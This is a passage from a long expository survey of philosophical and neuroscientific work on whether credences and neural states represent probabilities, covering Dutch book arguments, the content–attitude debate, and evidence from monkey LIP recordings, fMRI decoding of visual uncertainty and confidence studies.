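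### From preferences to numbers

Representation theorems use a person's preferences in general, instead of a single betting price. The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known one in 1954. It shows that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility, and exactly one assignment of probabilities fits those choices. One condition is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Savage also used preferences to compare levels of confidence, so that a person counts as more confident of rain than of snow if they would rather have a prize that they win if it rains than the same prize if it snows.

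Elliott notes that the theorem concerns only preferences, so it does not itself show that these probabilities describe confidence. Jackson adds that real people's preferences often violate the conditions and do not always reflect their credences. For example, many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk.

Elliott therefore starts from a realist view, on which confidence is a psychological quantity that helps cause preferences and does not reduce to them. Realists have to explain what makes the numbers assigned to credences meaningful. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in one proposition and 0.33 in another need not be three times as confident in the first, just as 99°F is not three times as hot as 33°F.

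Sometimes comparisons of confidence are enough to fix an observer's probabilities, without asking for a number or offering a bet. Elliott describes two cases with four possibilities each, which could be four tilts of a grating: left, vertical, right and horizontal. In the first, the observer is equally confident in vertical, right and horizontal, and as confident in left as in any two of them combined. If vertical has a probability of x, left must have 2x. The four probabilities add up to 5x, so x is 1/5 and left has a probability of 2/5. In the second, the observer is still equally confident in those three, but as confident in left as in all three combined, so left has a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6.

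In other cases, comparisons leave the numbers open. If a person is more confident that it will rain than that it won't, the probability of rain could be 0.51, 0.99 or anything in between. Elliott argues that the link between confidence and preference can then supply the missing information. In the approach Elliott adapts from Ramsey, preferences first establish a scale of equally spaced utilities, which then helps fix the probabilities. For example, if a person is indifferent between 2 units of utility for certain and 3 units if it rains and none otherwise, the probability of rain is 2/3, twice the probability of no rain.

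Elliott argues that, in some circumstances, we cannot explain why ratios of confidence are meaningful without mentioning how confidence affects preferences. This supports the idea that the way a state is used helps determine which of its numerical features are meaningful, just as ratios between firing rates matter only if later processing responds to them. It does not imply that confidence is the same thing as preference.

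A realist also needs people to have reasonably stable degrees of confidence. Norby (2015), in *Uncertainty Without All the Doubt*, collects evidence from behavioural economics and cognitive psychology that people's apparent degrees of belief vary. If a person's apparent credence in rain changes with how someone asks about it, a single number will poorly explain what the person does. Neural states may have an advantage here, because researchers can record them from moment to moment and see whether the state itself varies or the variation comes only from the method of measurement.

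### The Dutch book argument

Credences are supposed to satisfy the axioms of probability, so a person's credences in rain and in no rain should add up to 1. The Dutch book argument is a traditional defence of these axioms. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. They are therefore willing to pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and another 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't.

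| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the two bets | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Payment from the bet on rain | 1 | 0 |
| Payment from the bet on no rain | 0 | 1 |
| **Overall result** | **−0.20** | **−0.20** |

The person has paid 1.20 for a sure return of 1. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could make money by buying the bets instead. The person would sell the pair for 0.80 and have to pay out 1.

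Credences in combinations of possibilities can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose an observer's credences are 0.1 in left and 0.3 in vertical, but 0.5 in "left or vertical". The observer will buy a bet on the combination for 0.50 and sell separate bets on left and vertical for a total of 0.40. The payouts cancel out whatever the tilt is, so the observer loses 0.10.

The argument assumes that the person will trade at these prices and will not refuse a second bet because of the first. Real people can notice that the two bets together guarantee a loss, and the Zen monk never bets. The argument is more convincing as evidence of an inconsistency than as a prediction that the person will lose money. The person values the two bets together at 1.20, even though they are worth exactly 1 whatever the weather.

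Rescorla explains that objective probabilities do satisfy the probability axioms, whereas credences should, and a person is rational to the extent that their credences do. Jackson reports that epistemologists once treated credences as coherent by definition, but most now accept that people can have irrational ones. They also accept credences that are vague or cover a range, such as 0.6 to 0.8.

### Neural states that break the axioms

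If a person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain still has credences, then breaking the probability axioms should not by itself disqualify a neural state from representing probabilities. The state could be representing them badly. Suppose one signal in the brain represents a probability of 0.6 that a grating leans left, and another represents a probability of 0.6 that it does not. Either signal could be correct on its own, but they cannot both be correct, because the two probabilities must sum to 1.

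Researchers may not notice incoherence in neural signals, because decoding can remove it. If the signals for two possibilities are both firing rates of 60 spikes per second, a decoder that rescales them to sum to one will give each possibility a probability of 0.5. The formula for a population code includes this kind of rescaling, so the decoded distribution is coherent whatever the firing rates are.

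Behaviour could reveal the problem. Suppose the observer can swap a bet that pays 1 point if it wins for a certain 0.55 points. An observer who acts on a probability of 0.6 for each claim will keep a bet on "left" and, on another occasion with the same grating, a bet on "not left". The two bets pay 1 point in total, whereas swapping both would have paid 1.10. An observer who acted on probabilities of 0.5 would have swapped both times. The same check works on any system that gives separate probabilities for a claim and its negation, including a language model.

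There must be a limit to how incoherent the signals can be and still represent probabilities. If the signals for "left" and "not left" always rose and fell together, they would look more like a measure of alertness or contrast than like two probabilities. The probabilistic interpretation is better than its rivals partly because the signals tend to conform roughly to the axioms.

Colombo and Fresco raise the problem that an experience may have nothing to assign numbers to, which is different from assigning the wrong numbers. A person whose credences in rain and in no rain are both 0.6 can at least think of both possibilities. If no way of seeing a grating corresponds to "not vertical", there is no second credence for the first to conflict with, so the problem is more basic than vulnerability to a Dutch book.

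### Content or attitude in perception

Philosophers distinguish being 70 percent sure that it's cold from believing that there's a 70 percent chance that it's cold. The first is a graded attitude, whose content is simply that it is cold and whose strength is 0.7. The second is a belief about probability. The 0.7 is part of its content, and the person may hold the belief without reservation. Gross asks which of these is the better model for perception.

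If the probability belongs to the attitude rather than to its content, the visual system represents tilts with various strengths and never represents a probability. Gross would still call such states probabilistic, but on Sprevak's definition only probabilistic content makes a representation probabilistic.

One of the four considerations Gross discusses is sophistication. To believe that something has a probability of 0.7, a person needs the concept of probability, which young children and many animals probably lack, although they can be more or less sure of things. This could favour the attitude view, which is less demanding. But the comparison with children's thinking may be misleading. Gross notes that the capacity to represent simple features such as tilt is arguably innate or nearly so, and evolution could have supplied the ability to represent probabilities along with it.

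The content view also seems to need objective probabilities to make the content accurate or inaccurate. Gross replies on its behalf that a state can represent something that does not exist, as some philosophers say of colours. Gross's second reply is that Bayesian theories of perception already seem to assume objective probabilities, since the likelihood describes how variably the senses respond to a stimulus. The posterior is harder to account for, because if a grating has a definite tilt of 9 degrees, it is unclear what objective fact a probability of 0.12 for tilts above 12 degrees is supposed to match.

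The clearest argument for placing probabilities in a state's content is that a single state could involve several of them. Gross adapts this argument from the philosopher Frank Jackson's 1975 objection to adverbialism, a theory that describes experiences entirely as ways of perceiving, without content. On that theory, a person who sees a red square and a green circle perceives redly, squarely, greenly and circularly, and so does a person who sees a green square and a red circle. The theory therefore cannot specify which colour goes with which shape. Similarly, if one visual state represented an object as red with a probability of 0.9 and as square with a probability of 0.6, a single strength of attitude could not capture both numbers.

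Gross knows of no clear model of this kind. Models often assign a probability to each of many hypotheses, but together these form a single distribution. A pair of states, one for colour and one for shape, is not enough, since believing P and separately believing Q is different from believing "P and Q". Shea, replying to Gross, agrees that a real case would favour content and offers a candidate. In a 2008 study of people judging the overall direction of a field of moving dots, Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli found evidence that different parts of the field had different probabilities. Whether this is the case Gross wants depends on whether the whole field has one representation or many.

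The remaining consideration is that the same mental sentence can be reused as a belief or a desire, which is a good reason to separate its content from the attitude. A neural vehicle might similarly keep representing one tilt while its activity rises and falls with that tilt's probability. A defender of the attitude view can say that the level of activity is the strength of the attitude. But Shea replies that the level could equally well be a vehicle for part of the content, so reuse does not settle whether the probability belongs to the attitude or the content.

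Shea's own test is whether the match between represented and actual probabilities explains success and failure. Suppose a neural state developed in an environment where, whenever it occurred, objects were moving at an average of 100 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of 10. The environment then changes, and the average becomes 95 and the standard deviation 15. If the speeds follow bell curves, a system that relied on the old distribution would treat speeds between 80 and 120 as about 95 percent likely, but they now occur about 79 percent of the time. Shea suggests that the probabilities belong to the content if the size of this mismatch explains how often the system's actions go wrong, and otherwise to the attitude, which he calls the manner of representation.

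The test can work even when the world contains only a definite fact. A state that assigns probability 0.9 to what turns out to be true is closer to the truth than one that assigns it 0.1. On the logarithmic score, a standard measure, the first state is off by about 0.15 bits and the second by about 3.3.

Ordinary credences seem to pass this test too. A gambler whose credences match the actual frequencies will usually do better than one whose credences don't, and the size of the mismatch helps explain the losses. This is a problem because, if passing the test were enough for probabilistic content, very few graded attitudes would lack it. Shea restricts the test to states simpler than thoughts, and accepts that the distinction between content and manner may not apply to such states, or that there may be no definite answer about how it applies.

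Gross suggested that the attitude view provides an easy answer to Block's objection about mere sensitivity, because a state's functional role determines which attitude it involves. Shea partly disagrees, because not every effect of a state belongs to its attitude. For example, the time at which a representation occurs can affect later processing without making the system more or less sure of anything.

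The distinction between content and manner would be easier to apply to a system that kept track of both risk and uncertainty. A creature with no idea how a die behaves might give each face a probability of 1/6. After many rolls, it might give the same probabilities but be much surer of them. Shea suggests treating the 1/6 as content and the sureness as manner. He notes that even here the sureness could be further content about the creature's own state.

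### The same dispute about belief

Epistemologists disagree in much the same way about credences. Jackson sorts their views into three groups. Some philosophers reduce belief to credence above a threshold, others reduce credences to beliefs about probability, and dualists think neither reduces to the other.

Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends a version of the view that credences are thoughts about probability. In his example, Amy has a credence of 0.5 that her package has been delivered. On this view, her credence is a thought that the delivery is 50 percent probable.

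The view that probability is part of a thought's content makes complicated attitudes easy to describe. Amy might think that if the mailman is at least twice as likely to be back from vacation as the post office is to have lost the package, then it is 50 percent likely that the package came. On this view, she has one thought with a complicated content, whereas a philosopher who treats probability as a strength of attitude may need a new kind of attitude for every such sentence. The view might also explain why credences should obey the probability axioms, because a person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would have two inconsistent thoughts. Lennertz admits that this explanation works only if the ordinary concept of probability has the structure that the axioms describe.

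Amy's thought has to be about some particular kind of probability, and Lennertz settles on evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. The thought cannot be about objective chance, because the package has either arrived or not, so the chance is already 0 or 1. There is no obvious frequency for it to be about, and saying that it is about her own credence would be circular.

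The philosopher Jason Konek's version of the inscrutable evidence argument is an objection to this proposal. A reliable mathematician tells Amy that the package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Lennertz uses a very large prime number, 2^82,589,933 − 1, as an example. Suppose the claim is that this number ends in 1 or 3. Amy knows that every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a credence of 0.5 in the claim seems reasonable.

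But her evidence is conclusive. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and 82,589,933 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so 2^82,589,933 ends in 2. The prime is one less, so it ends in 1. A perfect reasoner with her evidence would be certain that the package had arrived. Amy hasn't done the calculation, but she knows that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1, so she has a credence of 0.5 without believing that the evidential probability is 0.5.

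Lennertz replies that Amy can accept a claim without believing it. He takes the notion of acceptance from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Acceptance depends on context and lets a person rely on a claim in deciding what to do without being committed to its truth. Amy might accept that delivery is 50 percent probable when deciding whether to go out and look for the package. Lennertz develops this reply in two ways. On the first, such acceptances are credences, so credences are still thoughts about probability, though not always beliefs. On the second, acceptances are not credences, so Amy's attitude is not a counterexample.

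Both versions avoid the argument, but each has a drawback. If acceptances are credences and acceptance depends on context, Amy's credence might change with her practical situation while her evidence stays the same. If acceptances aren't credences, Lennertz has to deny that Amy has a credence of 0.5, though most people would say she does.

Amy has enough information to determine an answer but has not worked it out. A circuit is in a similar position when it has received a measurement and the contrast of a grating but has not computed the posterior. If neural states represented evidential probability, a circuit that took shortcuts in computing the posterior would misrepresent how well its information supported each tilt. If the probabilities were strengths of attitude, the circuit would be less than ideally rational, but it would not misrepresent anything.

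*Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* (2025) proposes doing without credences. On this account, confidence is a metacognitive feeling (a feeling about one's own thinking) that comes in degrees, rather than a kind of belief. People also have ordinary beliefs whose contents include probabilities. The paper proposes that these feelings and beliefs together explain everything that led philosophers to posit credences.

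This account distinguishes the probabilities in a person's beliefs from how sure the person feels, although the word "confidence" is often used for both. For example, a person can feel completely sure that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The account is of limited use for the visual cortex, which presumably has neither beliefs nor feelings. But if it is right about people, researchers should not expect a single neural state to match both the probabilities in a person's beliefs and the person's feeling of confidence.

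### Realism about Bayesian models

Rescorla applies the notion of credence directly to the processes that cognitive scientists study. Like most of those scientists, he takes it as primitive and does not define it in terms of bets or preferences. He argues that when a Bayesian model explains something successfully, we have good reason to think it at least approximately describes real mental states and processes.

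Gross uses the example of drivers, who tend to speed up in fog because low contrast makes motion look slower than it is. A well-known Bayesian explanation is that the visual system expects slow speeds, and that this expectation has more influence in fog because the signal fits a wide range of speeds about equally well. A realist holds that something in the visual system assigns higher probabilities to slower speeds, while an instrumentalist says only that the system behaves as if something did.

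The model's success in explaining behaviour does not show which of them is right. Gross points out that many algorithms that approximate Bayesian inference contain no states that represent probabilities. They have only probabilistic transitions, in which one state leads to another with a certain frequency. Almost any computation also fits some generative model. Rescorla's argument is therefore strongest when a model's separate parts, such as the prior and the likelihood, explain behaviour in new conditions as well as those researchers built the model for.

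Realism about the model also leaves open where the probabilities are. Gross notes that Rescorla does not have in mind representations of probability, so Rescorla's realism is closer to the attitude view. The claim that some neural state has a probability as its content goes further. Some philosophers doubt that perception and credence fit together at all. Alex Byrne's *Perception and probability* (2021) concludes that there is a real tension between probabilistic thinking and perception that isn't probabilistic.

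### Marking, signalling and being confident

In a 2022 paper that *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* discusses, the philosophers Geoffrey Lee and Nico Orlandi propose a broader category than credence. They define probabilistic states as ones that "in some sense mark or represent information about the probabilities of distal conditions". Distal conditions are states of the world outside the body, such as the tilt of a grating. Lee and Orlandi contrast this notion with the epistemologist's degree of belief. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* presents their notion as an alternative in which the probability is part of what an experience represents and comes from the perceiver's interactions with the statistics of the environment.

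The definition is useful because it allows perception to be probabilistic without making it a kind of belief. But the phrase "in some sense mark" is so broad that it could include mere correlates of uncertainty, such as a neuron's response to contrast.

Kowalsky (2020), in *Confidence and Objective Probability Signaling in Perceptual Systems*, draws a finer distinction between two things a perceptual system might do. It might signal an objective probability, in particular the probability that one of its own representations is accurate, and it might also assign a level of confidence. Someone who looks at a cube through fogged glasses may be only moderately sure that it is a cube. Kowalsky asks whether the visual system has its own level of confidence, separate from the person's.

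To answer this, Kowalsky identifies two typical features of confidence in ordinary thought:

- **Reliance:** the more confident a system is in a claim, the more its later processes depend on the claim's being true to gain some benefit or avoid some loss.
- **Support:** higher levels of confidence tend to come from information that supports the claim more strongly.

Support and reliance could in principle vary independently. A drug that made people bet heavily on whatever they saw would increase reliance without improving support. A signal that perfectly tracked the accuracy of vision, but was not used by any later process, would have support without reliance. It would indicate a probability but would not amount to confidence.

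Kowalsky argues that perception has both features. The main evidence is a 2002 experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks in which people combined sight and touch. Kowalsky infers that the perceptual system contains states that track noise and so signal how likely each sense is to be accurate. These states also control how much the combined estimate relies on each sense, so they count as levels of confidence as well as signals of probability.

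Kowalsky requires only that levels of confidence be ordered from lower to higher, and leaves open whether they have any richer structure. The main evidence also comes from cue combination, which a rule of thumb can handle just as well. A brain could have perceptual confidence in Kowalsky's sense even if nothing in it had the ratios or additivity of credences.

### Credences and neural states side by side

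The table compares a credence with a neural state that meets a reasonable version of the four conditions.

| | Credence | Neural state representing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Bearer** | A whole person | A group of neurons or a circuit |
| **Subject matter** | Any claim the person can consider, such as rain tomorrow | Usually one feature of the present scene, such as tilt |
| **How researchers attribute it** | Bets, preferences, reports and comparisons of confidence | Recordings, decoders, interventions and behaviour in new tasks |
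| **Coherence demanded** | A rational person's credences should satisfy the axioms across all claims | At most, the probabilities for one feature should fit together |
| **Accessibility** | Typically available for reasoning, decisions and reports | Possibly available only to particular later processes |

Philosophers usually attach credences to propositions, while neuroscientists describe distributions over quantities. This difference in subject matter is smaller than it looks, because in the standard mathematics of probability, as Rescorla notes, both attach to sets of outcomes. The proposition "the tilt is above 12 degrees", for example, is the set of all tilts above 12 degrees. A distribution over tilts therefore gives a probability to every such claim about tilt, but not to claims about other things, such as tomorrow's weather.

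A person's credences can differ from the probabilities represented by a circuit in their brain without either set being incoherent, because one set belongs to the person and the other to the circuit. A driver who has read about the effects of fog may have a high credence that the car is going faster than it looks, while the driver's visual system still represents slow speeds as more probable. If both probabilities were the driver's own credences, the driver would be open to a Dutch book. Since they are not, the conflict is no more irrational than a visual illusion that persists after someone has explained it.

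Accessibility matters most when researchers use one kind of state as evidence for the other. People's reports and bets show what information has reached the decision stage, which may be only a summary of what earlier circuits represent. Someone could therefore have coarse or incoherent credences even if their visual cortex represented a detailed and coherent distribution. Conversely, someone could reason their way to well-ordered credences about a grating from its faintness and their past mistakes, even if their visual system represented only a best guess.

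## What recordings from brains show

People's bets and reports do not establish what earlier circuits represent, so several research groups have recorded from those circuits. The best-known recordings come from the parietal cortex of monkeys and the visual cortex of monkeys and people. In the parietal cortex, neurons' activity tracks the evidence for a choice. From the visual cortex, researchers have decoded uncertainty about a stimulus's tilt.

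### Adding up evidence in the parietal cortex

Yang and Shadlen (2007), in *Probabilistic reasoning by neurons*, trained two monkeys to choose between a red and a green target after seeing four shapes appear half a second apart. Eight of the ten possible shapes had weights of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, positive if the shape favoured red and negative if it favoured green. The other two had infinite weights, one for each colour. The four weights added up to the base-10 logarithm of the odds that red would bring a reward. For example, weights of 0.9, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.7 add up to 0.4. The odds are 10^0.4, or about 2.5 to 1, so red has about a 72 percent chance of bringing a reward.

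The shapes can form 715 combinations, ignoring order, which makes it hard to memorise an answer for each. Both monkeys learned to favour the target that was more likely to give a reward. The influence of each shape on their choices roughly followed the order of the weights, although neither monkey learned the weights perfectly.

The researchers recorded from 64 neurons in LIP, an area where many neurons fire when a monkey plans to look at a particular place. One of the two targets was always in the place that the recorded neuron responded to. As each shape appeared, the neuron's firing rose or fell with the log odds that choosing that target would be rewarded. A tenfold increase in the odds added about 1.4 spikes per second after the first shape and an average of about 2.5 after the second, third and fourth.

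Yang and Shadlen checked several other explanations. A preference for some shapes over others could not explain the firing, because the colour of the target in the neuron's preferred place changed at random. The same shapes sometimes supported that target and sometimes counted against it, and the firing changed accordingly. The coming eye movement alone could not explain the firing either. When the researchers subtracted the average firing for each choice, the remaining activity still followed the evidence, but the effect shrank to 0.6 spikes per second after the fourth shape.

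While the shapes were appearing, the variability of the firing fitted a signal that varied by degrees. It did not fit another possible explanation, that the monkey fully favoured one target after each shape and changed its mind when the next one appeared. In that case, intermediate firing rates would have been averages of high and low rates from different trials.

These results are strong evidence of structural resemblance. Bayes' rule combines independent pieces of evidence by adding their log likelihood ratios, and each shape changed the firing by an amount proportional to its weight. The firing matches log odds rather than probability. On the best-fitting line, raising the odds from 1:1 to 10:1 adds as many spikes as raising them from 10:1 to 100:1, although the first change increases the probability from 0.5 to 0.91 and the second only from 0.91 to 0.99.

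The evidence for exclusive function is weaker, because the neurons also responded to the appearance of the targets and reflected the monkey's choice. Shea's worry that LIP might represent expected reward also applies here, because the rewards were equal. But a signal proportional to expected reward would hardly change between odds of 10:1 and 100:1, so the linear relation with log odds is some evidence against that explanation.

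*The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate* (2024) used fMRI to look for a similar signal in people as they reported probabilities with a slider. In one region on the left side of the brain, activity rose with the log odds of each person's own answer, even after the analysis controlled for expected reward, the person's certainty and preparation to move.

Neither result shows that the brain uses these signals as probabilities. A monkey could learn a score for each shape, add the scores and choose red whenever the total is positive, without treating the total as log odds. Unequal rewards would help distinguish these possibilities. If the reward for green were three times the reward for red, a monkey that used the odds should choose red only when the odds of red exceeded 3:1, which corresponds to a total above 0.48. A monkey that had learned a cut-off of zero would have to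 learn a new one.

Other signals for probability may not rise steadily as the probability increases. In *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain* (2025), 26 people watched sequences of 420 items, each either A or B, while a 7-tesla MRI scanner measured their brain activity. They had to keep estimating the probability of A, which sometimes changed without warning. In a non-monotonic code, the response to a probability might be greatest at 0.5 and lower at both 0.2 and 0.8. Such a response fails Maley's requirement that the signal never fall as the represented quantity rises. Several such responses with different peaks could still preserve which probabilities are close together, much as neurons tuned to different tilts preserve the order of tilts. The study also treated people's confidence in their estimates as a separate quantity, which distinguishes a 50 percent chance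 of A from uncertainty about what the chance is.

### Decoding uncertainty from the human visual cortex

In 2015, Ruben van Bergen, Janneke Jehee and colleagues looked for signs of uncertainty about tilt in brain activity. They showed 18 people gratings at random tilts and scanned visual areas V1, V2 and V3 with fMRI. After each grating, the person rotated a bar to match its tilt.

The researchers first modelled how the activity in each part of these areas depended on tilt and how it varied from trial to trial. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate a probability distribution over tilts from the activity on a single trial, and took the width of that distribution as their measure of uncertainty. Gross stresses the importance of using single trials, because data pooled over many trials can form a distribution even if the brain represents only one value on each trial.

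In the experiment, decoded uncertainty was greater for oblique gratings than for horizontal and vertical ones, which people judge more accurately. For the same tilt, people's answers varied more on trials with greater decoded uncertainty. People also tend to judge nearly vertical or horizontal gratings as more oblique than they are, and this bias was stronger when decoded uncertainty was high. According to Gross, the several models of this bias all predict that it grows with the width of the likelihood.

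The second result, from the fixed-orientation analysis, is that uncertainty and behaviour vary together even when every grating has the same tilt, so something inside the observer must be changing. This answers a simple objection to the first result, that vertical gratings might produce both a distinctive pattern of activity and accurate answers without anything in the brain carrying uncertainty.

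Later fMRI experiments extended these results. *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity* reports one that used contrasts of 1, 5 and 10 percent. Decoded uncertainty was greater at lower contrasts, and these differences predicted people's behaviour. This links the decoded measure to a familiar cause of uncertainty, but changes in contrast also affect visual activity for reasons other than uncertainty.

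In 2019, van Bergen and Jehee studied how the previous grating biases people's judgments of the current one. An observer who expects the world to be fairly stable can benefit from using the previous tilt, and should rely on it more when the present signal is more uncertain. Suppose the previous grating gives an estimate of 10 degrees for the present tilt, with a variance of 12, and the new measurement is 20 degrees. If the measurement has a variance of 4, the best estimate is 17.5 degrees. If its variance is 12, the best estimate is 15 degrees. Van Bergen and Jehee measured uncertainty from visual activity and found that people's biases were consistent with this strategy. This is better evidence that the brain uses uncertainty than a correlation with errors would be, since noisy activity could produce errors even if no later process took the noise into account.

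An object moving up and one moving down leave streaks with the same orientation, so a system that uses these streaks might favour the true direction but also give some probability to the opposite one. *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* (2023) reports decoded distributions with these two peaks. A mean and a variance could not describe this shape, so the finding bears on how much of the distribution the brain represents. Decoded uncertainty also predicted how variable people's answers were after the analysis allowed for the direction of motion and differences between people. The Bayes factor was 157, meaning the data were 157 times as probable if this relationship existed as if it did not. Overall brain activity, head movement and eye position could not explain the result.

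### What fMRI cannot show

The decoded distribution describes what a researcher should believe about the tilt after seeing the scanner's data, and is not a direct reading of what the brain represents. The scanner adds noise and misses most of the detail in the neural activity, so a researcher may be very unsure of a tilt that the observer sees clearly. The experiments therefore rely on whether decoded uncertainty varies with behaviour, because its absolute size is weak evidence of how uncertain the observer is.

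Much of the lost detail concerns individual neurons. Each fMRI data point pools the activity of many thousands of neurons in a small block of tissue called a voxel. If two neurons in a voxel fire 10 spikes each on one trial, and 4 and 16 on another, the total is 20 both times, even though a later circuit could respond very differently to the two patterns.

This matters because rival codes use different features of the activity to represent uncertainty. In the population code described earlier, precision depends on the total number of spikes. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* instead proposes that the size of the fluctuations in a neuron's gain, the factor that multiplies its responses, represents uncertainty. Those fluctuations can differ between neurons in the same voxel, so adding up the neurons' activity could hide most of them.

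The fMRI signal also follows changes in blood flow, which take seconds. A sampling circuit might go through many possible tilts in that time, and the scanner would blur them together. So if a decoded distribution has two peaks, the brain might have represented both possibilities at once, switched between them, or represented them in different groups of neurons. Even a better decoder cannot distinguish these cases if they produce the same measurements.

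### A task that needs more than a best guess

Recordings from individual neurons avoid some of these problems. In 2020, Edgar Walker, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues reported recordings from electrode arrays implanted in V1 of two macaques. The monkeys saw drifting gratings and had to sort each into one of two classes. Both classes had the same average tilt, but the tilts varied much more in one class.

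In this task, the best answer depends on the observer's uncertainty. Suppose both classes have an average tilt of 0 and are equally common, but their standard deviations are 3 and 15 degrees. The observer should choose the narrow class if the measured tilt is close enough to 0, and the wide class otherwise. The best boundary depends on the measurement noise, because a noisy measurement can be far from 0 even when the true tilt is close to it. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ degrees, measurements from the narrow class have a variance of σ² + 9 and those from the wide class a variance of σ² + 225. The best boundary is where the bell curves for the two classes' measurements cross.

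| Standard deviation of the noise | Best boundary | Boundary from the rule 4.5 + 0.9σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 6.3° | 6.3° |
| 5° | 8.9° | 9.0° |
| 10° | 13.4° | 13.5° |
| 20° | 22.4° | 22.5° |

With a measurement of 10 degrees, the monkey should choose the wide class if the noise is 2 degrees and the narrow class if the noise is 10 degrees, so a best guess of 10 degrees is not enough to decide between the classes.

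The researchers trained a deep neural network on 80 percent of the recordings and used it to decode a likelihood function for each of the remaining trials. They then compared a model of the monkeys' choices that used the full likelihood function with one that used only a point estimate of the tilt. The full-likelihood model predicted the choices better.

To see whether the stimulus itself explained this advantage, the researchers compared trials with the same contrast. If all the useful information about uncertainty came from differences in contrast, the decoded likelihoods should not have helped predict choices in these trials. The researchers also compared trials with the same tilt, in case some tilts affected both the neurons and the choices. The full likelihood still predicted choices better, which suggests that changes inside the monkeys' brains affected both the decoded uncertainty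 and their behaviour.

The result is good evidence that V1 carries information about uncertainty that is relevant to the choice, but it does not show that the brain represents the whole likelihood function. The competing model had no uncertainty signal that varied from trial to trial, so a model with only a best estimate and a variance might have predicted the choices equally well.

Gross notes that Walker's team needed fewer theoretical assumptions than van Bergen's, because a neural network can learn the relation between activity and tilt from the recordings. But a more flexible decoder also increases the risk of the readout fallacy. The link with the monkeys' choices reduces this risk, since there is no obvious reason why information the monkeys ignored would predict their choices. Still, the link doesn't show that later areas read V1 in the same way as the decoder.

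### The monkey's own estimate of contrast

Lippl and colleagues point out that a brain's estimate of contrast can vary even when the contrast is fixed, which is a serious objection to the fixed-contrast analysis. The same grating may produce more spikes on one trial than on another because the monkey is more alert or because the gain of its neurons has drifted.

Suppose a grating produces 25 spikes on one trial and 16 on another. With the population code described earlier, the posterior would have a standard deviation of 4 degrees on the first trial and 5 on the second. But the monkey's brain might instead treat the spike count as a sign of contrast, so that the grating seems fainter on the second trial. If the monkey had learned to use a wider boundary for faint gratings, it would behave the same way whether the neurons represented uncertainty or contrast.

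Holding the tilt constant does not remove this problem either, because the estimate of contrast can vary while contrast and tilt stay the same. Researchers would need to test for source invariance by using several sources of uncertainty.

The objection is weaker under Shea's more lenient condition, which allows a state that responds to contrast to represent precision. But a fixed-contrast analysis alone cannot show that V1 meets the stricter standard of source invariance.

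### From decoded uncertainty to confidence

Laura Geurts, Jehee and colleagues asked whether people have access to the uncertainty in their visual cortex. In an fMRI experiment published in 2022, people reported the tilt of a grating and how confident they were. They were more confident on trials when the distribution decoded from visual cortex was narrower. Activity in the insula, the anterior cingulate and the prefrontal cortex was related to both the decoded uncertainty and the reported confidence.

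One would expect processes that use a signal from the visual cortex to be in these further areas, so the result adds to the evidence that the brain uses this signal. However, a third factor such as attention could separately sharpen visual activity and raise confidence. The result is weaker evidence that the brain uses the signal as a probability, since many rules would make people less confident when uncertainty is greater.

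Behavioural evidence suggests that people may follow one of these other rules. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, gave people two categorization tasks in which a Bayesian observer would have to account for sensory uncertainty in a specific way. People did account for uncertainty, but simple heuristic models described their reports better than Bayesian ones. The result held when the researchers changed the source of uncertainty, the task and the way people responded, and when they made the Bayesian model more flexible.

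The right-hand column of the table above shows that such heuristics can be hard to detect from choices alone. An observer who starts with a boundary of 4.5 degrees and adds 0.9 degrees for each degree of noise will almost always make the same choice as a Bayesian observer. The monkeys in the 2020 experiment might have used a rule like this, and the advantage of the full-likelihood model would not reveal it.

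Block describes another apparent departure from probability. Hakwan Lau, Megan Peters and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy as they judged whether noisy images showed faces or houses. The participants' decisions depended on the strength of the activity for both options, but their confidence depended only on the activity for the option they chose. Suppose the evidence for a face has a strength of 10, and the evidence for a house has a strength of 9 on one trial and 2 on another. The probability that the image shows a face should be much higher on the second trial, but a person who considered only the winning option would be equally confident both times.

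Block accepts that this result is compatible with probabilistic representation. The visual cortex could represent both probabilities even if the process that produces confidence reports used only one. But later processes would then fail to use the state fully as a probability.

### Uncertainty or competition

Block applies the competition account described earlier to the 2015 fMRI results and argues that "degree of cortical competition" describes what van Bergen's team measured just as well as "cortical uncertainty" does. The account doesn't require any state to represent a probability. It holds that there is more competition when a grating is oblique, that answers vary more when there is more competition, and that the visual system relies more on its biases when it detects a lot of competition.

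Block is also sceptical of inferring that the brain computes a likelihood from the fact that researchers can decode one. Researchers can combine the responses of many neurons to work out a likelihood, but the brain has no "inner eye" that looks at the whole population. Block knows of no proposed mechanism for combining the responses, and thinks we should treat the likelihood as a useful fiction until someone finds one. Gross replies that every account involving populations of neurons needs such a mechanism, presumably including Block's own account of competition.

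Gross replies more specifically that simple versions of the competition account may not fit the data. Block points out that neurons tuned to 30 degrees respond substantially to a vertical grating, although the grating does not look at all as if it might be tilted by 30 degrees. This response is compatible with a probabilistic population code, in which a neuron's firing is not proportional to the probability of its preferred tilt. In the population code described earlier, a neuron that prefers 30 degrees fires at about a third of its maximum rate when the grating is vertical. With 64 spikes across the population, the posterior for a vertical grating has a standard deviation of only 2.5 degrees, so a tilt of 30 degrees is 12 standard deviations away and has practically no probability.

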